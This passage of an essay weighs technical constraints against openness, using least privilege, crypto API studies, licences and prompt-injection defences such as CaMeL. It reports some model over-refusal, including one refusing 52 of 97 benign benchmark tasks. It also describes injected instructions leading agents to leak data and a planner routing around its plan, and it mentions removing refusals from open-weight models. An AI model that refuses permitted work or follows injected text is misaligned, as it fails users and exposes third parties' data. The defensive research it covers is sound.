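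| Interface | The function for serving notice rejects a date that is too soon | A developer finds a lower-level function without the check |
| Contract or licence | The terms forbid screening applicants with it | Nobody outside the firm can see a breach |
| Vetted access | Only registered letting agents can open tenants' records | Somebody borrows an agent's account |

Software permissions and interfaces limit what people can do even if they haven't read the rules. A contract works only if people know about it and expect someone to notice a breach, but it can forbid using a system for a particular purpose, which software usually can't detect.

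### Least privilege and safe defaults

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out security principles that engineers still follow. Under least privilege, every program and user has only the permissions needed for the job. Under fail-safe defaults, software refuses access unless someone has granted it, so a forgotten setting is more likely to cause an inconvenience than a leak.

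Least privilege suits unanticipated uses because nobody has to predict the attack. An assistant that can only read a calendar can't delete a tenant's records, no matter how someone tricks it. But whoever sets the permissions has to know what the job is. A payroll program does the same job every month, while a general-purpose agent may get a different one with each request. Its developer is therefore tempted to grant every permission it might need.

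Defaults matter most to people who never change them. Early versions of MongoDB, a popular database program, accepted connections from any network without a password. That was tolerable on a company's private network, but many people ran MongoDB on the open internet. In early 2017 attackers wiped tens of thousands of these databases and demanded ransoms. Later that year MongoDB changed the default so that a new installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Operators now have to turn on outside connections themselves, which gives them an occasion to think about passwords. The new default did not protect databases already running. A stricter default can also break things for existing users, as the manifest-only proposal for MCP would have done.

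### Interfaces that are hard to use wrongly

Designers can also remove the choices that people tend to get wrong. Encryption is a good test, because insecure encryption code runs as smoothly as secure code. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, recruited 256 Python programmers through the code-sharing site GitHub and gave each of them one of five encryption libraries. The designers of cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl had aimed for ease of use, while the designers of PyCrypto and M2Crypto had not claimed to. The programmers had to create and store keys and encrypt text, and some also had to validate a certificate.

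A PyCrypto user has to choose a cipher, a mode and a starting value. The default mode encrypts identical blocks of text identically, so patterns in the original remain visible. PyNaCl's designers made most of these choices in advance.

Among solutions that worked, the odds of being secure were about 25 times higher with Keyczar than with PyCrypto, 19 times higher with cryptography.io and 11 times higher with PyNaCl. These figures compare odds rather than probabilities, so if 20% of PyCrypto solutions were secure, for example, 25 times the odds would mean that about 86% of Keyczar solutions were. The estimates are imprecise, and Keyczar's could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 95.

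However, Keyczar was so hard to use that few people got it to work. By Acar and colleagues' figures, its 37 users attempted or skipped 91 tasks and produced 23 working solutions. Eighteen of those were secure, which is 78% of the working solutions but only about a fifth of the tasks. Users complained bitterly about the documentation.

Examples seem to have mattered as much as the interface in some cases. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, an obsolete cipher, and nine of them cited blog or forum posts that contained insecure code. No M2Crypto user chose an insecure cipher, although the library allowed it. The first search results for M2Crypto happened to use a secure one.

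In 78 of 396 working solutions (19.7%), the programmer believed the code was secure when it wasn't. Years of Python experience made no noticeable difference to security. Nobody validated a certificate securely with any library.

The participants were unpaid volunteers, many dropped out, and the study compared each library together with its documentation, so it can't isolate the effect of a simpler interface. A later experiment supports the general point about hidden traps. *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code* (Brun, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested 129 developers on 22 Python interfaces and found that they reasoned less accurately about those with easily overlooked security pitfalls, replicating an earlier result for Java.

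### Agents that plan before they read

An agent's interface is harder to simplify because any text the agent reads might influence what it does. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can be reliably safe, and they recommend building more limited ones. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any harmful action, and they describe six ways to approach this.

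| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make a poor choice more likely by altering the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the wording of an email the agent was going to send |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | Get the wrong document counted as an invoice |
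| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the value that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before any data arrives | Corrupt values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first search |

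CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines two of these patterns and adds a check on data. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to send the landlord the price from a plumber's latest email.

1. A planning model, which sees the request and the tool descriptions but not the email, writes a short program: find the email, extract the price, send it to the landlord.
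2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the email and returns the price.
4. The software labels the price with its sources and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

If the plumber's email includes an instruction to forward the tenant's bank statements, the program won't forward them, because it has no step for doing so. The email can still contain a false price, and a policy based on where data came from can't detect that.

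CaMeL has stopped nearly all attacks in tests, but estimates of how many ordinary tasks it can complete vary widely. AgentDojo, a common benchmark, contains 97 such tasks in settings such as email and banking, along with malicious instructions hidden in the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with its security guarantee. A revised version of the CaMeL paper reports 77%, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reran CaMeL and found that it completed only 29.9% of the tasks, though it blocked all 629 attacks. The rerun used an adapted version of CaMeL's code, which may explain some of the drop.

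Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can make it look stronger than it is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models with attacks that changed in response to earlier failures. One filter stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of the adapted ones succeed. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models.

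*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main reason for that loss. If the plumber's email says the price is in an attachment, an ordinary agent opens the attachment, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for one. In a test based on industrial maintenance, CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Better planning therefore seems to reduce the loss without eliminating it.

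Some requests can't be planned in advance. When a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, the agent's actions depend entirely on outside text. Ma and colleagues found that fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on such requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on two more specific kinds of request. Preventing outside text from determining an agent's actions removes much of this danger, but it also rules out some of the open-ended work people want agents for.

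CaMeL itself treats the user's request as trustworthy, which is reasonable when a person types it but can fail when another agent writes it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent took requests from another. A person asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants, and the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent, protected by CaMeL, never acted on the instruction, but it pasted the summary, with the instruction inside, into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trustworthy and emailed the data to the outsider, even though every agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The remedy was to send requests and data through separate channels.

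In the wider test, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the new channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no extra defence, but the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that result as evidence of general robustness.

### Licences and vetted access

Code can restrict an agent's actions, but people have to agree on what purposes it may serve. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the weights of its Llama models, and the policy attached to the models forbade military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them linked to the army, had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence. Meta called this unauthorised but could not withdraw the copy. Within days, it allowed American defence agencies to use Llama. A licence lets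 its owner make exceptions quickly, but it mainly restrains people who have something to lose from a lawsuit or bad publicity.

A company that keeps the weights can instead decide who gets which capabilities. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" cybersecurity level in its own safety framework. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that such a model may be able to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The broadly released version reviews code and fixes flaws. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), it refuses requests such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows an attack works. OpenAI gave the advanced functions first to a small group of testers and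 planned to extend them through Daybreak, its programme for approved cyber defenders.

A hospital's security team and a criminal could send the same request for an exploit, and vetting users supplies some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks. It also avoids refusing everyone. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across leading models. Models can also refuse ordinary tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 when Peters-Gill and colleagues ran them with no attack present, perhaps because the setting resembled a security test.

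Vetting establishes who somebody is more easily than what they will do. An approved employee may misuse the model or lose a password, and a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to vouch for him. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so the company profits from approving customers as well as from appearing careful. It is too early to tell whether the restriction has prevented any attacks.

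### The case for leaving uses open

Saltzer, who had helped define least privilege, also co-wrote the best-known argument for keeping shared systems simple. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers which functions belong in a network and which belong in the programs that use it. Its main example is a file transfer.

1. The user wants the file to arrive intact, but errors can occur on the line, in the machines along the way, or while either computer reads or writes its disk.
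2. A check inside the network can't catch an error on the disks.
3. The program at the receiving end therefore has to check the whole file, whatever the network does.
4. Once it does, the network's own check is worth having only if it saves time.

This argument is about correctness and overhead, not directly about new uses. But a network without special functions for files can carry telephone calls just as well, so keeping the network simple leaves room for new uses. Witchel's lecture handout *End-to-end Arguments in System Design* (2025) quotes the original paper's warning that the argument is a guideline, not an absolute rule.

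The argument assumes that the program at the end can make the check and that its developer has a reason to. Anthropic's defence of MCP's stdio transport relies on much the same assumption. If the developer leaves out the check, the application's customers may suffer.

Zittrain (2006), in *The Generative Internet*, argues directly for unplanned uses. He calls a technology generative if a broad public can build new things with it and share them without anyone's approval. Zuckerman (2006) lists the four marks of such a technology: it makes hard tasks possible, suits many purposes, is easy to master and is widely accessible.

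1. Many of the most valuable uses of personal computers and the internet came from outsiders.
2. The people in charge of a system can't reliably recognise such uses in advance.
3. If outsiders had needed permission, some of these uses would never have appeared.
4. It is therefore worth tolerating some abuse to keep a system open.

History supports the first premise. In *Law and Technology* (2009), Zittrain points out that established companies backed closed networks such as CompuServe and Prodigy, while the open internet produced disruptive inventions from obscure places. As with successful protocols, though, this evidence is selective, because people remember the surprises that worked.

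Whether the third premise holds depends on how strict the gatekeeper is. Apple has reviewed every app in its iPhone store since 2008, and outsiders have still invented many uses for the phone. A gatekeeper that earns money from variety will approve most things. But Apple also kept rival browser engines off the iPhone for years, and nobody can know what developers would have built with them.

Zittrain feared that viruses and other attacks would drive consumers towards locked-down devices, so some constraint may be necessary to keep a system open. In a passage quoted by Nova (2009), he says that a generative system needs internal security and enough enforcement against undesirable uses, without requiring perfect enforcement.

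*Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2005) argues that people who share a network often have opposing interests, as a music company and a file-sharer do, or an employer and an employee. A design that settles such a dispute favors one side, and the other side will try to break the design. The paper advises designers to leave room for different outcomes and to keep whatever is in dispute separate from the rest of the system. Internet domain names, for example, both identify machines and display trademarks, so legal fights over brands affect the system that computers use to find one another.

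This is good advice when every party can take part in the contest. A publisher can block a crawler and a customer can switch browsers, but a tenant whose records leak through an MCP server has never heard of the protocol and has no setting to change.

### Constraints that provoke workarounds

Clark and colleagues also describe what happens when internet providers forbid home customers to run servers unless they pay more. Customers can disguise the traffic, much as developers of other software imitated Claude Code to use its cheaper subscriptions. The provider then loses control over the servers and can no longer tell what kind of traffic it is carrying.

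Licences can provoke workarounds too. The programmer Douglas Crockford released software for JSON, a common data format, under a licence requiring people to use it "for Good, not Evil". Nobody could say exactly what that forbade, so some Linux distributions refused to include the software. The programming language PHP replaced its JSON parser in 2015, largely because of the licence. The clause probably prevented very little harm, but it led to a small incompatibility, because the new parser rejected a few number formats that the old one had accepted.

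In the encryption study, PyNaCl's simplicity led to workarounds. It had no function for turning a password into a safe encryption key, so some users wrote their own, often with a method that left the key too easy to guess by brute force. Acar and colleagues conclude that a simplified interface also has to support the tasks that surround its main one. Otherwise it removes some dangerous choices but forces people to make others without help.

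An AI model can also write a workaround. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a CaMeL agent whose user asked it to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's fixed plan is supposed to prevent a file from directing the agent, but the planning model wrote a program with a separate branch for each tool and let the file determine which branch to run. The program technically kept to its plan, but with policy checks turned off, whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's actions. Turning the checks on blocked every attack in that study, but the agent's usefulness collapsed, which gives an operator who needs working software a reason to turn the checks off again.

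### Models that anyone can change

Open-weight models are a hard case for both sides. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models and found that removing a single pattern from their internal signals largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. Users can also delete a system prompt, disable a filter or ignore a licence, and vetting them is pointless once anyone can download a copy.

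Other constraints survive because the person running the model wants them. A firm that puts CaMeL around an open-weight model has no reason to remove it, because it protects the firm from malicious instructions in strangers' emails. A bank's permissions hold whichever model sends the request, because the bank enforces them. Publishing the weights therefore weakens constraints on the person who controls the model far more than constraints that protect that person. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is a partial exception, since a user who objects to the omission can't simply restore the knowledge.

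Open weights also support Zittrain's case, because no company could list every use of them in a vetting form. Gupta and colleagues could measure and restore the internal signal behind refusals only because they had the weights. Supporters of #Keep4o want the weights published so that they can keep a model its developer no longer runs.

But open weights show the weakness of leaving safety to the people at the ends. If someone uses a model to make sexual images of a classmate, the user could prevent the harm but doesn't want to, and the classmate has no control over the software. OpenAI can also extend Astra's advanced functions to more people next month, or publish its weights in ten years, but it could never recall weights it had published. So when the risk is uncertain, starting closed has the advantage of keeping both options available. That advantage is small if the company never reconsiders,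 or if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

### When a constraint is worth its cost

None of these works gives a general test for choosing between the two approaches, so what follows is an inference from their arguments and from the cases above. A constraint does more good than harm if

qH > B + W,

where H is the harm to expect without it, q the share of that harm it prevents, B the value of the good uses it blocks and W the harm from workarounds. Nobody can calculate B for uses that don't exist yet. That is Zittrain's strongest point, and it favours openness whenever H is small or easy to put right.

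Openness works well when people can learn by trial and error. Someone tries a new use, notices if it goes wrong, bears the cost and changes course. Constraint has a stronger case when one of those steps fails:

- The harm is severe or irreversible, so it can't be put right afterwards. A published set of weights and a deleted medical recording are both beyond recall.
- The harm falls on third parties, so the person experimenting has less reason to stop. An attack with an AI-written exploit hurts the owner of the computer, not the owner of the chatbot account.
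- The user can't see the failure. Programmers in the encryption study wrongly trusted about one working solution in five, and a doctor may not notice a drug that Whisper invented.

Using ARP to check whether a laptop has changed networks meets none of these conditions. If the check fails, the laptop briefly loses its connection and somebody fixes the software. A rule against this use would have had drawbacks and almost no benefit.

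Sexual deepfakes made with an open-weight model meet at least two of the conditions, but a licence that forbids them may still achieve little, because q is close to zero for people who ignore it. The conditions help to show where a constraint would be valuable, but designers still have to find one that works. A safe default that people can change may be enough when the main danger is a mistake they can't see, as with an encryption library, since most of its users want their code to be secure. Such a default is useless against someone who intends the harm. In that case somebody else has to control the constraint, such as the bank that controls the account or the company that still holds the weights.
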